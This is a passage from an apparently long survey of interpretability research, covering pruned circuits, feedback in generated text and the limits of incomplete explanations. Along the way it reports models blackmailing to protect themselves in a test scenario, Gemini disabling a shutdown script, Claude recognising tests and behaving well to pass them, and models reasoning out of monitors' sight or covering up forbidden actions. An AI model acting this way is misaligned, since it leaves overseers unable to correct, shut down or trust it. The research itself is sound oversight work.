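In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held, since the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked easy to interpret. But Drori found several signs that pruning had created mechanisms the original model did not use.

One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name was Mia. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size gives some indication of whether the model had the ability before pruning, but a small circuit with high accuracy is not enough to show that it did.

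In one circuit for the real task, pruning removed everything that determined which tokens an attention head attended to. The original head attended mainly to the name, but the pruned head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining channels carried almost no signal except at names. Some nodes also changed roles. One node's activation indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model but did not depend on that name at the same position in the original model.

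The most serious failure appeared on prompts unlike those used for pruning. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", the right continuation is "her". Drori pruned a model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On these prompts, a circuit could succeed by choosing either the pronoun that matched the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that followed that rule and almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

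The rescaling that offsets some ablations may also cause part of this problem. After pruning, the final normalisation step magnifies whatever remains, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. Holding the scale at its original value made circuits much larger. It also helped them generalise to same-gender prompts in one model but made them worse in another.

Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method and does not show that sparse training fails. In an important difference from OpenAI's experiments, Drori replaced removed nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter who appears to belong to the OpenAI team replied that their own experiments had generally found smaller circuits with averages, and called the evidence that nodes change behaviour "very crisp".

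Another commenter suggested a harder test in which an adversary chooses which omitted nodes to remove and which to leave running. If the effects of two omitted nodes cancelled out, the adversary could expose the pair by removing only one. The commenter's team makes the adversary use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

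### One weight in every context

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying each weight over the full range of text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

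They tested each rule twice, first keeping the weight only where the rule applied, then keeping it only where the rule did not apply. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 1, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only elsewhere leaves an increase of 8, the recovery is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, which is 0.8. A rule needed a score of at least 0.75 to pass and could apply to no more than half of all positions.

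Of the nonzero weights sampled from an OpenAI sparse model, 15.0% had a rule that was reliable on new text, as did 9.6% of those from Drori's sparse model, 1.5% from Drori's ordinary model and 0.4% from Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights considerably easier to describe, but most weights failed the test even in the best model. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with larger effects on the loss passed.

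Some rules may have failed because they could refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open one string and close another. When the rule could also use the eight preceding tokens, it scored 0.83. The weight's role had looked chaotic only because the first rule left out the context that determined it. However, a passing rule only identifies when a weight matters and does not explain what the weight computes.

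### Architectures designed for localisation

In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) propose building localisation into the hardware. They argue that fast links between processors encourage networks in which everything interacts with everything else. Slower links would force more work to happen within each processor, which would need to be more powerful to compensate. Training would also penalise interactions among many features, so that the model used them only when they improved its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

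They start from a type of statistical model that adds up a separate function of each input, $y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$. An input's contribution never depends on the other inputs, so the model meets the atomist standard exactly. Language doesn't work this way, because "good" means something different after "not". Adding a function for every pair of inputs would allow for this, but 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 such functions, and covering every triple would take about 166 million more.

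The proposal is conceptual, and Seet and colleagues claim only that localised systems could compete on smaller datasets. They cite an earlier experiment in which penalising long connections made networks more modular with little loss of performance, though only on small tasks. Making each unit more powerful could also make the unit itself hard to understand, so that researchers could locate the step without being able to explain it. Seet and colleagues acknowledge that the functions of biological neurons are hard to express in familiar mathematical terms.

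### Whether a substitute explains the original

If ordinary models remain much cheaper, people will continue to use them, and a well-understood sparse model will be useful mainly for what researchers can learn from it about ordinary ones. Work on modular addition gives reason for caution about such inferences. Networks trained on the same sums switched between the Clock and Pizza algorithms when researchers changed their width or attention. Removing 99.9% of a model's weights is a much larger change, so a sparse model may use a different algorithm from an ordinary one.

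Two models can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that a transcoder could reproduce the behaviour of a toy model with a known mechanism while replacing several successive steps with a sum of single steps.

Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They also trained the combined system to work when some layers came from one model and some from the other. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on whether a line of code should end in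 a colon had a weaker effect.

These results suggest that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in compatible ways. They don't show that the ordinary model uses the same nine connections, because an intervention can succeed by supplying information that the model would normally obtain in another way. Checking the ordinary model for failures predicted from the sparse circuit would be more informative. For example, if it also miscounts brackets in long lists, at the predicted lengths, it probably averages them too.

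Even then, the algorithm would carry over to the ordinary model more readily than its location would. The bridge maps a single channel in the sparse model to a direction in the ordinary model's activations, and that direction may involve many neurons that also do other things. Researchers would know what to look for, but they would still have to find which components implement the algorithm and whether the same ones do so in other contexts.

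## Feedback through generated text and the environment

Most of the experiments so far measured a model's next token or a short answer. Language models also write texts of thousands of tokens, and each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the tokens that follow. This is known as feedback. It might prevent localisation even if researchers understood what every part of the network does at every token.

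### Where the loop is

In one pass through a standard transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. This limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out in one pass, so models write down intermediate results and use them as input to later passes, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*.

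After each pass, a program outside the network draws one token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and adds it to the text. The next pass starts with that token at the bottom layer. Results from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only in this way.

Generated text is also a narrow channel. With a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. Later passes also attend to keys and values from earlier positions, but anyone who has both the text and the weights can recompute them.

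Feedback loops can also include other programs and people. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI systems can use tools, browse the internet, run code and work with other agents. When a model writes a command, another program runs it, and the result becomes part of the text that the model reads next. A user's reply also becomes part of that text.

### The argument from feedback

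The case against localisation can be set out in five steps:

1. Localising a behaviour means assigning it to parts of the network and describing what each part contributes.
2. During generation, what a part does at one token affects the text, and the text affects what the same part does later.
3. When influence runs in a circle, nobody can separate the contributions.
4. Some of the influence also runs through things outside the network, such as random draws, users and other programs.
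5. A behaviour that takes many tokens therefore belongs to the whole loop, and researchers can't localise it in the network.

The second and third steps apply the holists' point about interactive dynamics to written text. The usual reply is that any finite run can be unrolled into a graph without loops by treating each pass as a separate copy of the network. A head at token 40 influences token 41, which influences the copy of that head in the next pass, so nothing influences its own past. The random draws become extra inputs to the graph, and fixing them fixes everything the model writes.

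Unrolling refutes the third step for transformers, but it leaves a very large number of attention links to search. Each head links every position to itself and to all earlier positions, so a text of $N$ tokens has $N(N+1)/2$ links per head. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied solutions to maths problems that averaged 4,208 tokens. Their model has 48 layers with 40 heads each, so a solution of that length involves about 17 billion attention links, any of which may contain the cause of the last word.

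The explanation can be much shorter than the graph because the copies of a component at different tokens all share the same weights. If an induction head follows one rule, that rule covers its copy at every token. This shortcut fails for components whose roles change with the text, and a model that generates text changes its own context as it writes.

### Small effects over many tokens

Suppose an intervention on one head leaves each next token unchanged with a probability of 0.9. By the usual standards of circuit research, that is a modest effect. If the chance is the same at every step, the probability that 20 tokens all stay the same is

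$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

Even an intervention that spares 99.9% of tokens would leave a text of 4,208 tokens intact only about 1.5% of the time.

The calculation does not measure what happens after the first change. The model might replace "so" with "therefore" and reach the same answer, or it might take a different approach and never return to the original one. An effect on one token can therefore grow into a large effect on the outcome or disappear, whatever its initial size. Measuring the effect on the outcome requires letting the model continue writing many times, because each run is one sample from a wide range of possible texts.

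### Finding the sentences that steer an answer

Bogdan and colleagues made the problem smaller by treating sentences as the units. They chose ten maths problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they had the model write 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. Among the latter, they kept those in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. If $q(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ with the sentence, and $p(a)$ is the share without it, the sentence's importance is

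$$\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose there are only two answers, and the right one comes up 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. The importance is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 0.38 nats.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. But a calculation may be inevitable once the model has chosen a plan, in which case the plan is the better place to look for the cause.

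In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first headed for 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations with the right answer rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

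This locates the behaviour in the text but doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. Bogdan and colleagues began to address this by identifying "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. How strongly each head did this was fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. Ablating receiver heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. However, the measure is confounded with a sentence's position, and knowing that a head attends to plans doesn't explain how the model carries them out.

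The researchers also tried to map which sentences depend on which by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for later ones changed. The results correlated weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. A more serious problem is that when *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the blocking analysis on two 32-billion-parameter models, the scores predicted the logical links between steps no better than assuming that each step depends on the most recent ones. Either the method is too crude, or what influences a sentence often differs from what the sentence logically follows from.

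*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more precise measure. Its method, AttriCoT, fits a causal model to the results of several interventions and scores how each one affects the sentence the language model wrote. The blocking method, by contrast, records any change in the predictions at that point in the text, including changes among words the language model didn't choose.

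### Sentences that come back

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may have no effect because the model writes it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a fictional scenario where models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times. They also measured each sentence's resilience, which is the number of times they had to intervene before its content stayed out of the text.

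Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival takes precedence, disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. The usual measure of importance, which lets the removed content reappear, had shown little difference between the categories.

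Resilience is the textual counterpart of self-repair, so researchers again have to remove the replacement as well as the original. Replacements for a sentence are harder to list in advance than backup components, because the model can word the same content in many ways.

The choice of replacement also matters, as it does when researchers ablate a head. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. On average, handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other texts had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning had much larger effects when the model itself produced them at that point, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Earlier studies that relied on handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much written reasoning matters.

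Some influences on a model's answer are spread across many sentences of its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they selected a piece of reasoning that never mentioned it. They copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue, and repeated this with more and more of the text. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had slightly influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, as models given the hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

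The sentences resemble the populations of heads in Gao and Gao's circuit, except that they are spread over time. To localise the hint's effect, researchers would have to identify what in the network biases each of these choices. It could be one mechanism that acts repeatedly or many that each act once, and resampling text can't distinguish the two.

### Tracing circuits from token to token

Single-prompt graphs treat everything before the current token as given, including text the model wrote. Suppose a prompt lists the prices of several items, and the model writes "the total is 48" and later uses that total to calculate a discount. A graph for the discount may trace back only as far as "48", although the prices determined that total.

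Recent methods follow such chains part of the way. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which attributes a stretch of output to earlier tokens. If the model generated some of those tokens itself, FlashTrace traces them back in turn, for a limited number of steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing with transcoders to selected tokens in a model's reasoning and combines the results into one compact graph per sentence.

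Both save effort by leaving out most of the unrolled graph. Errors accumulate from one generated token to the next, as they do from step to step within a single attribution graph. A complete account would also need to explain the words the model might easily have written instead, since a different random draw could have changed the rest of the text.

### Reasoning without written steps

Feeding written reasoning back into a model can also have little effect on its decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's choice about whether to refuse a harmful request can often be read from its activations early on, and that the text that follows largely rationalises that choice. In such cases, researchers should look for the decision in the first few passes.

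Models also increasingly solve problems without writing any steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as one of several changes that weaken oversight. The institute gave models competition maths problems and allowed no written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

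Other estimates support this. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to estimate how long people take on tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, estimates that Astra's figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This is a rough guess because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting a curve to the short-answer results alone gave two and a half hours, and adding ten imaginary benchmarks on which Astra scores zero reduced this to 19 minutes.

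The trend seems to come with general progress. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, that is, when it predicts ordinary text better. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives more evidence for the link with perplexity.

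This makes localisation easier in one respect and harder in another. A calculation that fits inside one pass has no feedback, so the argument from loops doesn't apply to it, and researchers can record every step. But the intermediate results stay in activations with thousands of dimensions instead of passing through a 17-bit channel in readable words. Researchers have to recover them with the methods for finding features and circuits, which are already incomplete for much easier problems.

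Text can also help a model without containing any reasoning. In the follow-up on Astra, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised the model's score on competition maths from 77% to about 89%, presumably because the extra tokens gave it more positions to compute at. A study of which sentences matter would find that the numbers do, but reading them would not explain how the model solved the problems.

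### Models that loop internally

Some models, called looped transformers, have a loop inside the network that sends activations through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra works this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

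An internal loop can be unrolled like an external one. Ouro-2.6B, an open model, runs its 48 layers four times, which unrolls to 192 layers in a row. It passes a state of 2,048 numbers per token from each round to the next. At 16 bits per number, that state can hold up to 32,768 bits, compared with 17 for a written token.

Looped language models apply the same weights in repeated rounds, but a component could still behave differently from one round to the next. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models and found that attention heads kept their roles across rounds. In six of the models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer had reached their final value after the first round, and later rounds mostly made the model more certain. In Huginn, only a third of the tokens had reached their final value after the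 first round, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 rounds to reach 90%.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found more variation in small models trained to follow a path from node to node and name the node eight steps ahead. On some paths, one model mainly advanced one node per round, but on others it advanced two. A second model, which had six rounds to take eight steps, advanced at an irregular pace.

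Wu and colleagues then trained linear maps that adjust the activations just before an extra round, without changing the model's weights. One map made the model advance one node with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two nodes with 98.2% accuracy. The behaviour of the shared layers therefore depends on the state they receive.

Much of this control works through attention. In three models, copying the attention patterns from an adjusted run into an ordinary one raised average one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, without changing the content that the heads copied. In a version of Ouro fine-tuned to track who holds a letter after a series of transfers, the same kind of patch raised correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256. This looks like rerouting, which would reconcile the result with the stable roles that Olszowiec and colleagues found. However, the adjustments were artificial,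 so they show what the state can select more clearly than what determines the state in normal use.

Experiments on looped models have to specify which rounds to intervene in, as well as which component. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wang and Reid found that Ouro rebuilds the relevant information in every round, so an ablation has to continue through all the remaining rounds. In Huginn, interventions had an effect only within a window of about two rounds. Someone who ablated a component in only one round could easily conclude that it doesn't matter. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each round repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through from its first layer to its last, which may be why information removed in one round can return in the next.

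### Behaviour that needs a user or a tool

The fourth step of the argument, that some of the influence runs outside the network, survives unrolling. Suppose a model reveals a password in 5% of its replies to a request for it, whatever came before. A user who asks once succeeds 5% of the time. A user who asks 20 times in a row succeeds in

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

of conversations. The network is the same in both cases, so nothing inside it can explain the difference between 5% and 64%.

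What the network does contain is a disposition, a tendency to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Its structure explains the fragility, but to explain why it broke, one also has to mention the fall. In the same way, the probability of a whole exchange is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$P(\text{exchange}) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x_t)\; E(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, y_t).$$

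Here $x_t$ is all the text before the model's $t$-th reply $y_t$, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, and $E$ describes how users and tools respond. Interpretability research can explain $\pi$, but learning $E$ requires studying the users and tools.

This division is a smaller concession to the holist than it may seem. A pattern in a model's outputs over a stated range of inputs is a disposition of the model, so researchers can localise it without explaining the user. Stating the range is difficult because the inputs that matter depend on what the model has already done. A coding agent reads error messages that its own mistakes caused, and a user's twentieth request follows nineteen refusals, which may make the next refusal more or less likely than 95%. A dataset of separate prompts will leave out many such inputs.

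Sometimes the environment also stores information that an agent's behaviour depends on. An agent might write a plan to a file and read it back hours later, when the original discussion no longer fits in its input. Deleting the file would destroy the plan without changing anything in the network. During those hours the plan is in the file, much as the pairing of "bar" with bad meals is in the activations and not in the weights. Researchers could still decompose this system if they counted the file as one of its parts, since the network makes the plan and acts on it, and the file stores it.

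## Whether an incomplete explanation is enough

Even the most thorough circuit studies leave part of a model's behaviour unexplained. How much this matters depends on what people need the explanation for. An explanation is adequate for a purpose if nothing it leaves out could change the answer to their question.

Suppose researchers understand some parts of a model, and on input $x$ those parts favour a harmless reply over a harmful one by a margin of $m(x)$. The other parts change the margin by $r(x)$. The model prefers the harmless reply whenever

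$$m(x) + r(x) > 0.$$

Researchers need this to hold for most inputs to predict what the model usually does, and for every input in the range to rule out the harmful reply. To rule it out, they therefore have to know how negative $r(x)$ can get in the parts they don't understand.

### What each purpose requires

An explanation can predict behaviour in a new context only if it accounts for whatever differs from the old ones. OpenAI's circuit for closing brackets left out more than 1,200 connections, but the researchers still used it to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists. The omitted connections evidently didn't interfere when the length changed, but they might after a change that nobody has tested.

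Fixing a fault can require much less than a complete explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that reflected the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

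The researchers repaired the test without knowing how the model recognises a test, but they needed evidence that the direction affected only the model's awareness of being tested. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the 8%. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but considers it important to check.

Finding the cause of an incident requires identifying what made the difference, and this may not require examining the network's parts. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, occasionally even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it could not reconcile the shutdown with the instruction to finish the problems. When they added that the shutdown took absolute precedence,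 the model always complied. The same change did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models, so their resistance may have another cause.

This method works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, warns that this reasoning is not a reliable guide and that researchers also need to check the mechanism.

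Ruling out a hidden behaviour requires the most complete explanation. DeepMind's team recommends testing understanding with an exercise in which one group of researchers trains a model to have a secret goal and another group tries to discover it. The second group can stop once it finds the goal. But to show that a model has no secret goal, the group would have to rule one out in every part of the model it doesn't understand.

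Average scores are little help in judging whether an incomplete explanation is enough. If a harmful behaviour affects one token in ten million, and an explanation that omits it is wrong by 10 nats on each of those tokens, the average error rises by only a millionth of a nat. Similarly, Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that sparse autoencoders might capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features and still increase the model's loss only slightly.

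The same problem affects a claim in the summary of Rob Wiblin's 2025 podcast interview with Neel Nanda. The summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to muddle through, if other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a harmful plan uses one concept at ten separate moments. If the detector can recognise that concept and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. But if the concept is among the 10% that the detector can't recognise, it will miss the plan every time, and monitoring more moments won't help.

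### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a detailed mechanistic account of a modern model is probably out of reach. They regard networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. They think AI researchers should begin with higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without following every molecule. Silberstein and Chemero made a similar argument about brains.

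One of their arguments is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte, so it would have to be a billion times smaller than the weights. They argue that if this were possible, a much simpler model could probably have done the same job.

This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against one of a single behaviour. The rule for an induction head takes one sentence because copying a repeated token doesn't depend on most of what the weights store. People can also use an explanation that is too long to remember, as engineers do when they look up one part of an aircraft's plans.

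Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, but much of a model's complexity is needed for cases that no simple rule covers, and safety risks often arise in those cases. They cite a 2021 study of a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until the researchers tried another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components for one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

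However, the same objection applies to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. This method finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to control properties such as honesty. A pattern for honesty is also a summary, and it may also fail in unusual contexts. The comparison with weather has a similar weakness. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because their effects average out, but a neuron that is inactive in nearly every text may determine the model's answer in a rare text that activates it.

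Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its record, and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disagrees, pointing out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model and that a method for explaining image classifiers helped produce a record-setting classifier in 2013. These successes show that partial explanations can be useful, but not that full ones are possible.

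### The argument that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that trained networks can handle data they have never seen, so they must have learned regularities. Anything regular has a shorter description. For example, an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce the whole movement of an ideal pendulum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

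Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a circuit behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. Some of Drori's pruned circuits chose the right pronoun by a rule the original model did not use. These circuits would pass the first test on some prompts but fail the second.

A short description may still be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compressed file is smaller than the original but not obviously more enlightening. They therefore need a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

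Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks also memorise some answers and sometimes rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", and the principle covers neither. It could therefore be true even if nobody can explain the exceptions that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Mechanistic explanations would then often be adequate for predicting typical behaviour, but rarely for ruling out a particular behaviour.

### Why DeepMind's team changed direction

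DeepMind's interpretability team similarly thinks that networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. The team's successes came from studying the legible structure, and it has seen little progress on the heuristics.

The team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025 it announced that it now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, uses the simplest method available, and measures progress on concrete tasks. It listed several obstacles to the earlier aim, but none shows that full localisation is impossible.

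| Obstacle | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Superposition, especially across layers | Researchers need a way to separate overlapping features, although Cammarata doubts that superposition is the main problem |
| Sampling, long conversations and tool use | Explanations of some behaviours have to cover many passes and the environment |
| Persistent errors in sparse autoencoders | One family of methods leaves out real concepts, some of which appear when the autoencoder is larger |
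| Self-repair | Ablating one part at a time gives misleading results |
| The cost of models designed to be interpretable | Developers are unlikely to use them in place of frontier models |

Together, the obstacles are evidence that the methods of 2025 were far from giving a full account, but Google DeepMind says it "can't rule out" that more ambitious goals would be achieved with time and investment.

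The team's other reasons are about priorities. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive within two to five years. It also thinks that too many researchers already favour open-ended science. Someone who expected AGI much later could accept all the technical evidence and still choose to continue reverse-engineering. The team accepts that it is giving up in a strictly technical sense, but says that near-complete reverse-engineering isn't necessary for making AGI safe.

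One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team accepts this might be true and thinks some researchers should continue with undirected work, so the disagreement is largely about how to divide people's time.

### Why Anthropic's team changed direction

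Anthropic's interpretability team also used to aim to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey attributes the change to the current needs of safety work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company wants to know what they were "thinking" at the time. These are reasons to want results soon, not evidence about whether decomposition would eventually succeed.

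An incomplete explanation may be enough to find the cause of one attack. But if models can hide more of their reasoning, people will increasingly need to rule things out, and an incomplete explanation is less likely to be enough for that.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) works at a different level of abstraction. It describes concepts that a model is currently representing and could report and reason with, without trying to trace every component that produces them.

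Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at position $t$ in layer $\ell$, and let $z_s$ be the residual stream in the last layer at position $s$, which is the same position or a later one. The researchers calculate how a small change in $x_t$ affects $z_s$, then average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

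$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}_{s \ge t}\left(\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_t}\right).$$

The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual final steps to produce a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

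The lens averages over contexts to separate a concept's general tendency to affect the model's output from its use in one particular context. This also makes the lens less sensitive to effects that vary with context. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the logit of "fake" by 1 in each of three contexts. The average is 1, so the lens detects it. Strengthening another direction raises the same logit by 3 in one context, lowers it by 3 in another and has no effect in the third. The average is 0, so the lens misses this direction, although it has a larger effect than the first in two of the three contexts.

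Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters, calculating a separate average for each, and combining the averages with weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. The new version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, but it still applies one fixed map to each layer, regardless of what text the model is processing.

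The original lens shows only a small part of a model's activity, which the researchers call the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and understand its input but performed poorly at complex reasoning. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the website Hugging Face, describes a model that seems to use a single fact about Spanish by two routes. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes the fact available for reports and flexible reasoning. The intervention disrupts only the second route, so an account of the J-space would omit the first.

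The incomplete account still led to a successful prediction. If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to express, training it to express ethical principles when interrupted should also improve its behaviour when it is not interrupted. The researchers tried this, and the model's behaviour improved. Removing the new concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement, which is good evidence that the concepts helped cause it.

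The lens can also help find problems. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But finding nothing suspicious with the lens doesn't rule out a problem, because a harmful habit might work automatically, outside the J-space. The standard lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

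### The case for continuing

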